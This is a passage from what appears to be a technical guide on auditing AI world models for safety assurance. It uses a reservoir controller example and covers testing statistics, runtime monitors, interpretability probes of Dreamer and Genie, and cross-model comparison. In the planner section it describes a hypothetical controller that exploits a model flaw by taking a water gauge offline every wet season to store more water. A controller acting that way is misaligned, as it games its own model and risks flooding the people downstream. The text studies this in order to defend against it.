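| 1 test in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 test in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting flaw B's trigger condition, running 10,000 tests gives a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and running 30,000 gives a 95% chance.

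Aguilar Martín's experiment fits the formula fairly well. The extra rule decided 2.5% of random games, so a sample of 40 games should miss it with probability 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. That would be about 7 of the 20 samples, and 10 actually missed it.

The formula also works backwards, to say what a clean record proves. Suppose all *n* tests have passed. The auditor asks how large *p* could be without making that result very surprising, say less than 5% likely. The limit is where

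(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The delivery van's 500 successful brake tests, for instance, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 6 bad stops in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

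Twenty years of river records contain 175,000 hourly readings, but readings from the same storm are not independent tests. With ten storms a year, the auditor has 200 tests of how the model handles storms, and the limit is 1.5% rather than 0.002%. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests, so results from twenty dry years are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a wet one.

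### Choosing the tests

The auditor can do far better than random sampling by raising *p*. The auditor already has a list of suspicious places from reading the model, such as the limit of 300 cubic metres a second that nobody could trace to a source. Combinations of conditions that are rare in the records, and cases where the proof has little margin, are also worth testing. *OPINE-World* (2026) applies a similar idea to game-playing agents, which prioritise exploring where their written model has been wrong.

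The auditor can then expose Flaw B with almost no effort by replaying every wet-season storm recorded while the gauge was working, but with the gauge marked as offline. This avoids waiting for a storm that knocks out the gauge. The first replayed storm above 300 cubic metres a second will contradict the model.

Auditors can't use targeted tests to estimate a failure rate, because these tests are chosen to over-represent situations where the model is likely to fail. An auditor who needs a failure rate for the assurance case has to run a separate set of tests that represents normal use.

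### Failure rates too low to measure

Random testing works for failure rates of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but safety requirements are often much stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

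Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough. Common faults show up first, so each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolate the record of a real program and calculate that it would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what a failure-free run says about the future. For an observer with no other information, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours with probability

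*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand without failure, and even odds of a billion such hours require a billion hours of testing.

Faster computers let engineers simulate the surroundings of ordinary software and run a year of tests in a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that the weak point then becomes the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right. Simulation is less help in testing a world model of, say, a river. Engineers can't speed up the real river, and a simulated river is itself a world model, so testing one model against the other shows only whether they agree.

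Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how aircraft makers justify such low failure rates. They examine the design so thoroughly that they can be, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults. Testing for *n* hours without failure then supports a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, instead of *n*. Ten thousand hours of testing can therefore justify the first 100,000 hours of use, and those hours become evidence for the next period.

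The mechanical checks and the reading of a world model could serve the same purpose, but 95% would be hard for them to reach. More than a fifth of experts' formal statements of published theorems still contained significant mistakes after careful review. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and whether it does depends partly on who is using the model.

### Planners that seek out the model's errors

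A planner might use a model to compare 1,000 plans for the reservoir. If the model is right about 999 of them but greatly overrates the last, it is 99.9% accurate, yet the planner will pick the bad plan every time because that plan has the best predicted result. Researchers call this model exploitation. It can happen without ill will when a planner searches for good outcomes in a model with errors.

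The controller could exploit Flaw B. When the gauge is offline in the wet season, the model treats 8.0 m as a safe water level instead of 6.9 m, which gives the farmers an extra 1.1 million cubic metres. If the controller also schedules maintenance and its goal is to store as much water as it safely can, it will take the gauge offline at the start of every wet season. The trigger condition, which came up by chance in 1 of 10,000 tests, will then occur every year.

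Aguilar Martín's board game has the same structure. Without the extra rule, any game that lasts 100 moves is a draw, so running down the clock appears to save a planner that is short of pieces, when it actually loses the game. Skilled play reached the 100-move limit in 28% of games, compared with 7% for random play. A check based on random games therefore rarely covers the positions that matter most.

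Aguilar Martín built a second game, Beacon, to show the point more starkly. The players can't see everything, so the model includes a function that works out which hidden situations are possible. Aguilar Martín put a flaw in this function by hand. The faulty function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner that relied on it lost every game.

Fortunately, the auditor can run the same search. When Aguilar Martín replaced just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner, the check found four mismatches and rejected the function. A search that simply tried to find a contradiction, without any planner, needed to look at only 17 positions. (In larger games, such a search could take impossibly long.)

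For the reservoir, the auditor can use an optimiser to find the plan that stores the most water while the model still predicts no flood. The plan will include switching off the gauge, and an engineer will know at once that something is wrong. The auditor can use the plan to choose which prediction to check next, without carrying it out. Here, the replayed storms can show whether that prediction is correct.

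Aguilar Martín also proves that the expected loss in score from a model's errors can't exceed the probability that the planner consults the model somewhere it is wrong. That probability covers the futures the planner considers and rejects, as well as the one it chooses. An auditor should therefore record every state the search visits and test a sample of those, rather than only the states that come up in operation.

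Developers can also make a model harder to exploit by training it on failures. *MLE-World* notes that a model trained only on programs that ran cleanly is least accurate on faulty ones, where accuracy matters most for the search. The paper therefore includes failed runs in the training data.

### Monitoring the model in use

Some errors will get through, so a runtime monitor should keep comparing predictions with observations while the controller runs. Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) describes a method for deriving monitors from a model by mathematical proof. Its running example is a water tank that must not overflow.

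Mitsch and Platzer check at every step whether the model could have produced the change that the sensors measured, because an alarm that sounds only when the water passes the top of the tank comes too late. For the tank, the new level must equal the old level plus the flow multiplied by the time since the last check, and that time must not exceed the agreed maximum. The flow must also be low enough that the tank can't overfill before the next check. A theorem prover derives these conditions from the model and proves that, as long as the measurements satisfy them, the model's safety proof applies to the tank's actual behavior.

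There are three monitors:

- The model monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones, to see whether the model can explain the change.
- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the world departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. In a simulation, the controller monitor detected a command that would have overfilled the tank. Later an unexpected extra inflow began, and the model monitor detected it two seconds later, at the next check. The fallback drained the tank in time because the extra inflow was small. Real sensors are less exact than simulated ones, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to partially observable systems.

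### An alarm with nothing to switch to

Suppose the reservoir now has a model monitor that compares the predicted and actual water levels every hour. The water is at 8.0 m when the worst dry-season storm begins. The model predicts a level of 8.65 m after an hour, but the actual level is 9.08 m, so the monitor detects flaw A, as it should.

The water is now 92 cm below the crest and rising by 108 cm an hour, so it will overflow the dam in 51 minutes. The alarm is correct, but the fallback of opening the gate won't prevent the overflow. The gate has already been opening for an hour and needs another hour before it lets any water through.

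A second outlet could save it. From the alarm to the end of the storm, two more hours of inflow bring 300 cubic metres a second, and the gate releases 120 in the last of them. If the second outlet releases *s* cubic metres a second throughout, the water rises by a further

(300 × 2 − 120 × 1 − 2*s*) × 0.0036

This must stay below 0.92 m, so *s* has to be at least 113, nearly as much as the main gate releases. A monitor that checks every 10 minutes would find the level 7 cm too high at the first check, and an outlet of 80 cubic metres a second would then be enough. The other remedy is to keep the water at 7.1 m from the start, which gives up 900,000 cubic metres of storage but needs no alarm.

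A fallback is useful only if it takes effect before the harm does and does not depend on the assumption that failed. Mitsch and Platzer's fallback is safe according to the model, and their guarantee holds only if the real system stays within a stated distance of that model. In the reservoir model, gates open at once, so opening the gate is a perfect fallback. For a real reservoir, an overflow channel with no moving parts is better, because it works even if nobody understands the gate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI systems generally, with simpler, conventionally engineered parts surrounding those that nobody fully understands.

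The monitor has a good chance of catching flaw A before it does any harm, because the first modest storm after installation reveals it. But with the gauge offline and the water at 8.0 m, no observation reveals flaw B until a storm brings more than 300 cubic metres of water a second. A three-hour storm floods the valley at anything above about 305 cubic metres a second, so a monitor is a poor substitute for testing for flaws of this kind beforehand.

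Safety margins have a similar weakness. Engineers add them to cover the difference between a model and reality, which works well when a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong answers. The reservoir's 6 cm of spare height will absorb a slightly weaker gate. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that in software, a small error can often have a large effect. In flaw B, one switch changes the inflow limit by 100, which is too much for the 6 cm to absorb.

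### When to test again

Each test result comes from one version of the model, used in one way, under one set of conditions. If any of these changes, the auditor has to decide which results still apply.

The clearest reason to retest a model is that it has changed, even if the change was a repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it didn't. Improving a model at one task can also make it worse at another. In *WorldLLM*, the language model predicted some events better after it received hypotheses learned by exploring the game, but its success rate for picking up one object fell from 100% to 71%. The auditor should therefore repeat the old tests as well as the one that failed.

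An AI author may not be able to repair its model from failed tests alone. When Aguilar Martín tried this with the missing rule, two sizes of GPT-5.4 failed to work it out, even with 54 real examples of the rule in action and 12 rounds of correction. When the description stated the rule, the program was right at the first attempt. Aguilar Martín tested only one program for each condition, and newer AI systems may well do better, but it still seems wise to find out why a prediction failed and to write the reason into the model's description. The auditor also needs fresh tests once the author has seen the failed ones.

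A model needs new tests when its controller changes, even if the model itself stays the same, because a stronger planner may find errors that the previous one never reached. It also needs new tests when it is put to a new use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* ties validation to the intended use and requires it before anyone relies on the model. A reservoir model that was good enough for planning irrigation still needs to be tested for controlling the gate.

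The world also changes as silt makes the reservoir shallower and the gate's motor wears out, and storms may get heavier. Zou argues that a system must keep checking during operation whether the conditions under which it was validated still hold. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising, so an operator who widens the monitor's tolerance to stop the alarms discards that evidence.

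Stanford Law School also asks who can stop a deployment when the evidence proves inadequate. At the dam, someone needs the authority to lower the water to 7.1 m on the day of the first unexplained alarm, even though nobody knows about the gate yet and the farmers are still asking for 8.0 m.

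## Inspecting learned models such as Dreamer and Genie

An auditor can replay recorded storms through a learned model as easily as through one written in code, but can't read the learned model's millions or billions of weights like a program. Researchers have several other ways of looking inside such a network, which they hope will show how it would behave in untested situations.

### How Dreamer works

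Dreamer is a series of AI agents that practise inside a learned world model. The third version, DreamerV3, keeps a memory *h* and a compressed description *z* of the current situation. Together these form its latent state, "latent" meaning internal to the network. At each step *t* the model receives an image *x* and performs four operations:

1. It updates the memory from the previous state and action: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁).
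2. It encodes the new image by drawing *z*ₜ from the distribution *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ).
3. It predicts the same description without the image, from *p*(*ẑ*ₜ | *h*ₜ).
4. It predicts the reward and reconstructs the image from *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ.

Training pulls the prediction in step 3 towards the encoding in step 2, and the outputs of step 4 towards the recorded reward and image. The model can then run without images, by using each predicted *ẑ* in place of an encoded *z*. The agent's policy practises on these imagined sequences, and training adjusts it to increase the sum

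*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where each *r* is a predicted reward and γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. Another network estimates the rewards that would come after the imagined sequence stops.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which has the same plan but larger networks. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a representation. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict these representations by cleaning up spoilt ones. Training mixes the true representation *z*₁ with random noise *z*₀:

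*z̃* = (1 − τ)*z*₀ + τ*z*₁

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The network takes *z̃*, the earlier frames and the actions as input, and training reduces the squared distance between its estimate and *z*₁. To generate a new frame, the network starts from noise and removes it in four passes. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from recordings to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

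Since the policy practises only inside the model, nothing in the real game corrects it if it learns to exploit a mistake there. But Hafner and colleagues prevented the part of the network that receives the task from influencing the part that predicts the world. This helps an auditor because the predictions change with the agent's actions but not directly with its goal.

### How Genie works

Genie, from Google DeepMind, generates a scene that a user can move around in. The first version, published in 2024, learned from videos of platform games that came with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It had three parts:

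- A tokenizer turned each frame into a short list of tokens.
- An action model compared each frame with the next and chose one of eight codes to describe what had changed.
- A dynamics model predicted the tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and codes.

Genie's eight codes are too few to describe a whole picture, so they came to stand for actions like "jump" and "move left". A user then supplied the codes by pressing buttons. Learning actions from video in this way could mislead an auditor. In videos of a reservoir, the same code might cover both "the gate closes" and "the rain begins", because the water rises after either, even though a controller can only close the gate.

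Later versions of Genie are larger, and Google DeepMind has published less about how they work. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) says that Genie 3 builds each frame from earlier frames and the user's last action, and has no explicit 3D model of the scene. The Decoder reports that it uses up to a minute of earlier detail. If a house is still there when the user turns round, the network has generated it again, and there is no list of objects where an auditor could look it up.

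*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version of Genie on 27 October 2026. This version relies partly on Google's Gemini models to interpret prompts, plan events and help keep the scene coherent, so an audit would have to cover several models. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, also lists the system's limits: it runs for a few minutes at a time, objects can change or drift, and it doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

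### Who can look inside

Outsiders can run Genie 4 but cannot access its weights, so only Google's staff can use most of the methods below. The model was first available to selected testers, then from 18 November to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Google DeepMind also plans to give some developers access through its programming interfaces, which would not expose the weights either.

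Dreamer is easier to study because outsiders can train DreamerV3 themselves on small tasks. The studies of Dreamer's internals described here all used that version. Training a copy is less helpful if the auditor has to approve one particular model, since two networks trained the same way can turn out quite different.

### Decoding imagined sequences

The most direct method is to decode imagined latent states into pictures and watch them. An auditor of a learned reservoir model would start it at a water level of 8.0 m, have it simulate the worst dry-season storm, and see how fast the water rises. If the result matches a recorded storm, the model is right about that storm. If it doesn't, the fault may be in the prediction or only in the decoder. Pictures also leave things out, such as whether a half-open gate is moving or stuck.

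Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compare the latent states directly. Let *f* be the true rule for the next state, *f̂* the model's version, and *r* the translation from a real state into a latent one. They call a model faithful if

*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

for every state *s* and action *a*, and if no two real states share a latent state. In other words, imagining a step must lead to the same place as taking the step and then encoding the result. Dalrymple and colleagues' sound abstraction has the same structure, except that it lets the model allow several results as long as the true one is among them.

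They measured agreement with R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. They trained DreamerV3 and two other models, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with an arm. Each model then predicted the outcomes of recorded actions in 1,000 new episodes per task.

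No model solved its task by modelling it faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their imagined states soon stopped matching the real ones. On the cart-pole task, the predictions of all three models diverged from the real states within 30 steps (0.6 seconds) when the models had learned from images. They were weakest at predicting speed, which a single image doesn't show. The evaluation used random actions, which may have led to situations that a skilled controller avoids, so the scores could be lower than in normal use, but a safety audit has to cover those situations too.

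This weakens a common argument for Dreamer. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, a 2026 paper, argues that checking whether a world model helps an agent act is a stronger test than looking at its pictures or probing its states. That may be true for building agents. But an agent that watches the real pole at every step can correct for a poor model, while a safety proof has no such observations to correct the model's errors.

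In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. The worse a model predicted the effects of actions, the less reward its agent earned (a rank correlation of −0.90). The error in predicting reward stayed small for all five. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting effects. These are five related models on one task, but they show that a model can predict reward accurately while predicting the effects of actions badly.

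### Probes

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a given fact from a network's internal state. To find out whether the reservoir network tracks the gate's position, an auditor would record the network's internal states and the gate's true position over many storms, train a probe to predict the position from the states, and test the probe on storms not used in training.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones, so it is similar to the first Genie but smaller. DIAMOND produces images by removing noise. The simplest probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND.

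They recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99. However, Zhang got the same score by running the probe on the raw image, without a world model, so that result is not evidence that the models learned anything. The result for the ball is better evidence, because the probe scored −1.31 on the raw image.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't decode. In one layer of DIAMOND, a simple probe scored −0.27 for the ball, while a slightly more complex one scored 0.91. The information may also be elsewhere in the model. In DreamerV3, Vakalis could decode the relevant quantity from the probabilities that the model assigns to *z* after receiving an image, but not reliably from the *z* sampled from them or from the memory *h*.

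A successful probe can mislead too, because it may find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a camera shows the reservoir's gate. The network compresses the picture into a latent state, and a probe can read the gate's position from it. Flaw A remains if the part of the network that predicts the water level doesn't use that position and still subtracts 120 cubic metres a second from the start of every storm.

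Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate the problem with a deliberately flawed cart-pole model. They gave the model the true state but added noise to its predictions of the next state. The probes still had a perfect R² of 1, but the controller performed worse.

Vakalis therefore proposes three checks in order. The auditor first tests whether a probe can read the quantity in real situations, then whether it can detect how real actions change that quantity, and only then applies the same probe to the model's imagined outcomes. Vakalis varied the motor commands in two simulated tasks, Cheetah and a finger that spins an object, and for Cheetah compared the real and imagined effects five steps later. An R² below zero here means predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

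| Task and model | Networks | R² on real outcomes | R² on imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | 5 | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

The LeWorldModel networks on Cheetah still tracked the action, and their internal states as a whole changed in roughly the right direction. But the part that encodes the robot's speed changed in a direction almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too much. A general comparison of internal states would have missed this. The exact scores deserve some caution because the probe explained at most a fifth of the variation even on real outcomes. Auditing a copy is risky because networks of the same kind can differ. In the last row, one of three such networks gave a very bad result and the other two gave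 moderate ones.

### Changing the internal state

An auditor can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and checking whether the predictions change. If switching the gate from "open" to "shut" in the latent state makes the predicted water level rise faster, the model uses the gate's position, at least in that situation. If the prediction stays the same, the model may not use the gate's position, or it may store a second copy of that information elsewhere.

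Zhang pushed IRIS's internal state by increasing amounts in the direction that a probe associated with the ball or the paddle. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses the information. But the experiment measured how much the predictions changed, and a large enough push in almost any direction would change them. A more convincing test would move the ball to the left and check that the next frames show it there, with everything else in place.

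*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a change to a model's internal state improved its predictions and whether the improvement lasted. It covered three models, DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM, on three tasks. Each model first generated four frames by itself. While it produced the fifth, the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state it would have computed from the real image, then let it continue for eight more steps.

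In CoinRun, a platform game, this correction raised the accuracy of STORM's terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. The correction improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but the benefit shrank over time in five, so an auditor who looked only at the first frame would have overestimated it.

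Copying in the right answer is possible only for someone who already has it. So Yao and colleagues also tried ten tools that had to work out the correction from the model's state and a description of what should change. These are the results for DreamerV3, in percentage points of accuracy gained:

| Task | Real state, first frame | Real state, next eight | Best tool, first frame | Best tool, next eight |
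|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (a survival game) | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.52 | 0.92 | 2.57 | 3.22 |
| CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

A tool beat the real state over the later steps in only one of the nine combinations, the pole on the cart. Many of the tools' gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Yao and colleagues then trained one tool on the effects of its corrections four steps ahead, which helped somewhat, most clearly with DIAMOND on the pole and cart. So an auditor who finds a flaw in a learned model can't yet count on removing it by editing the network's state. The alternative is retraining, which produces a new model that needs a new audit.

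### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and edits work only for facts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits internal states into separate features, and nobody has to say in advance what these are. It turns a state *x* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from the list. A typical training loss is

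‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … )

The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second keeps most features off, and a larger λ leaves fewer on at once. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies the method to models that combine prediction with robot control, instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

An auditor then looks at the moments when each feature is strongest and tries to name it. A feature that comes on whenever the gauge is offline would be a good lead to flaw B. It would not show how the feature affects the model's predictions, so the auditor next switches it on by hand and watches them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes this test, called steering, for networks that control robots.

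*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are best for discovering unknown concepts, which is what an auditor wants them for. But a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). Rare conditions are also the easiest to miss. If the gauge is offline in one state out of 10,000, representing that condition badly adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the autoencoder may never learn a feature for it.

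### Extracting a state machine

An auditor would rather read a program than a list of features. Sorting a network's latent states into groups and counting how often each action leads from one group to another can produce something close to a program. The result is a state machine, which is a table of situations and what may follow each one. The reservoir's table would have 160 situations (20 water levels, two gate positions, two seasons, and a gauge that is either online or offline), which a person could check in an afternoon or two.

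The table may not describe the network correctly. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests extraction on networks trained on an artificial process whose rules the experimenters know exactly. It first checks whether the extracted table predicts transitions that were not used to build it. Then it checks whether changing the network's state to match another row has the effect the table predicts. Passing both tests is good evidence that the table is correct for the situations tested. Failing may mean that the groups are wrong, or that the network has no neat set of states to extract. With a real river, the auditor has no known rules to compare the table with.

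The value of a good match between the table and the network depends on which one the controller will use. If the controller keeps using the network, a proof about the table holds only as far as the two agree. If it uses the table instead, the auditor no longer needs to audit the network. The table is a written model, so the auditor can run the mechanical checks on it, read it and test it against the world. It may have inherited flaw A, but the flaw would then appear as a row listing the gate as open in the first hour of a storm, which an engineer can object to.

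### Coherent maps and physical laws

Some tests need only a model's outputs, so outsiders can adapt them for Genie. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions from New York taxi rides. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, and probes could usually read the car's location from the networks' internal states. The researchers then compared routes to test whether the networks had learned a coherent map. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same continuations, while two that end at different junctions should differ in at least one continuation they allow.

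Networks trained on efficient routes often failed, and the maps reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in 100, the share of successful journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random routes did much better, presumably because their training data covered more of the city.

The same idea works for a reservoir. Suppose the water rises slowly to 8.0 m in one sequence and quickly in another, and the river, gate, season and gauge are now the same in both. The model's predictions from that point should agree. If they differ, the model does not represent the present state consistently. Predictions that agree can still be wrong. The written reservoir model would pass every such test, because its gate opens at once however the water reached that level.

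In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict well. Then they trained it further to give the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula wasn't Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The network apparently relied on patterns that worked for the orbits it was trained on. Its predictions for those orbits can still be accurate, but this removes the best reason to trust its predictions for unfamiliar ones, which would be that it had learned the law of gravity.

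Video models have shown a similar weakness. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated balls that moved and collided. The predictions were nearly perfect for speeds like those in the training data, but at unfamiliar speeds the generators tended to imitate the closest training examples. Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed simple physical events, gave video models the beginning of each, and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. Models that produced realistic pictures still broke basic physical principles, and realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy.

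Garrido and colleagues (2025) had a more encouraging result with a test borrowed from research on infants. They showed models a possible event and an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA, which predicts abstract features rather than pixels, often had the larger error on the impossible event. This shows that a model can learn that objects persist, but not that it can predict how fast a reservoir fills. The test also requires prediction errors, which users of Genie never see.

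These video models are older than Genie 4, which may not make the same mistakes. An outsider can check by generating a scene, turning around and coming back, and dropping a ball from two heights. Google DeepMind itself says that objects may drift before the user comes back.

### World models inside capable agents

Many AI agents have no separate world model to inspect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must nevertheless have learned one if it is good enough at a wide range of goals, and that outsiders can recover it from the agent's choices without seeing its weights. The theorem makes these assumptions:

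- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and doesn't act at random.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The recovery works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a sticky gate opens on command. The agent can press the left button, which succeeds if the gate opens in at most *k* of the next 100 attempts, or the right button, which succeeds if it opens in more than *k*. If a competent agent presses right when *k* is 50, left when *k* is 99, and switches at about 90, its behaviour implies that the gate opens about 90% of the time.

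Let *P* be the true probability of a transition. The recovered value is then off by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, if the gate sticks 10% of the time, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 15 in 10,000, so a recovered model could give the event zero probability and still be well within the limit. The agent would have to master goals with about 22,000 successive sub-goals to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. The theorem therefore offers little protection against flaws with rare triggers, and Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn low-probability transitions.

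They tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Others have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA helped to fund, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a version for agents that do well on average rather than at every goal. When part of the environment is hidden, different rules can produce the same observations, so even a competent agent's behaviour may not show which rules are true. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states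 that its goals never test.

A recovered model can still be wrong. The theorem guarantees accuracy only for an agent whose success rate is close to the best possible, and an auditor would generally need an accurate model of the environment already to know what the best possible rate is. Without that evidence, the procedure may recover only the model the agent acts on. In a variant of the theorem, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent plans well according to its own model, the procedure returns that model, even if it is wrong. For an agent whose model predicts at most 300 cubic metres a second when the gauge is offline, the recovered model would contain the same limit, which is flaw B.

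### Whether inspection can raise the level

Dalrymple and colleagues' scale assigns level 1 assurance to a trained black-box simulator. None of these methods yet justifies a higher level for Dreamer or Genie. A safety proof needs a limit on the model's errors in every relevant situation, but inspection covers only the situations and features that someone examined.

If an auditor could show that the reservoir network never underestimates a storm's peak by more than 10 cm, the controller could keep the water low enough that every predicted peak stays at least 10 cm below the crest. The proof would then hold even though nobody understood the network.

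It would also help auditors to know when the model is likely to be wrong. A common approach is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. Vakalis found that near the training data, disagreement was a good guide to which predictions had the largest errors, but it was a worse guide further away, where an auditor needs it most. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a wrong but confident prediction can make an unsafe action look certified, and that tests on clean data can miss hidden triggers.

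Extraction has the best chance of leading to a higher level, because it produces something experts can read. An extracted table could reach level 3 if experts audited all of it and the controller used it in place of the network. So far this is realistic only for small systems. A table for the reservoir fits on a few pages, but nobody could read one for all the scenes Genie can generate.

For now, inspection is most useful for choosing tests. For example, if a feature activates only when the gauge is offline, the auditor can replay last winter's storms with the gauge switched off, without understanding the rest of the network.

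## Comparing independently built models

An auditor can check a reservoir model against observations only for storms that have happened. If another author builds a second model of the same reservoir, the auditor can compare the two models' predictions for any storm, including ones worse than any on record. Where the predictions disagree, the auditor has something specific to investigate. Agreement is harder to interpret, because authors working independently often make the same mistakes.

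### Searching for disagreement

The auditor commissions the models from separate teams or AI systems and keeps each from seeing the others' work. The brief should specify the inputs and outputs, such as inflow in cubic metres a second and water level in metres, but not how to calculate one from the other.

Next, the auditor matches the models' states and actions. One model may record the gate as "open" or "shut" and another as an angle, so somebody has to decide whether 45 degrees counts as open or shut. Djaffal and colleagues have a program for small games that aligns players, states and actions before comparing two models. A bad match usually causes false alarms, but it can also hide a real difference.

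In the reservoir example, the new model has no gauge at all, because its author saw no reason why a gauge should affect the river. The auditor therefore matches each of its states with two states of the original model, one with the gauge online and one with it offline. A program then gives both models the same starting level and the worst storm that each allows:

| Season | Gauge | Water held at | Peak in the original model | Peak in the new model |
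|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Online | 8.0 m | 9.94 m | 9.94 m |
| Dry | Offline | 8.0 m | 9.94 m | 9.94 m |
| Wet | Online | 6.9 m | 9.92 m | 9.92 m |
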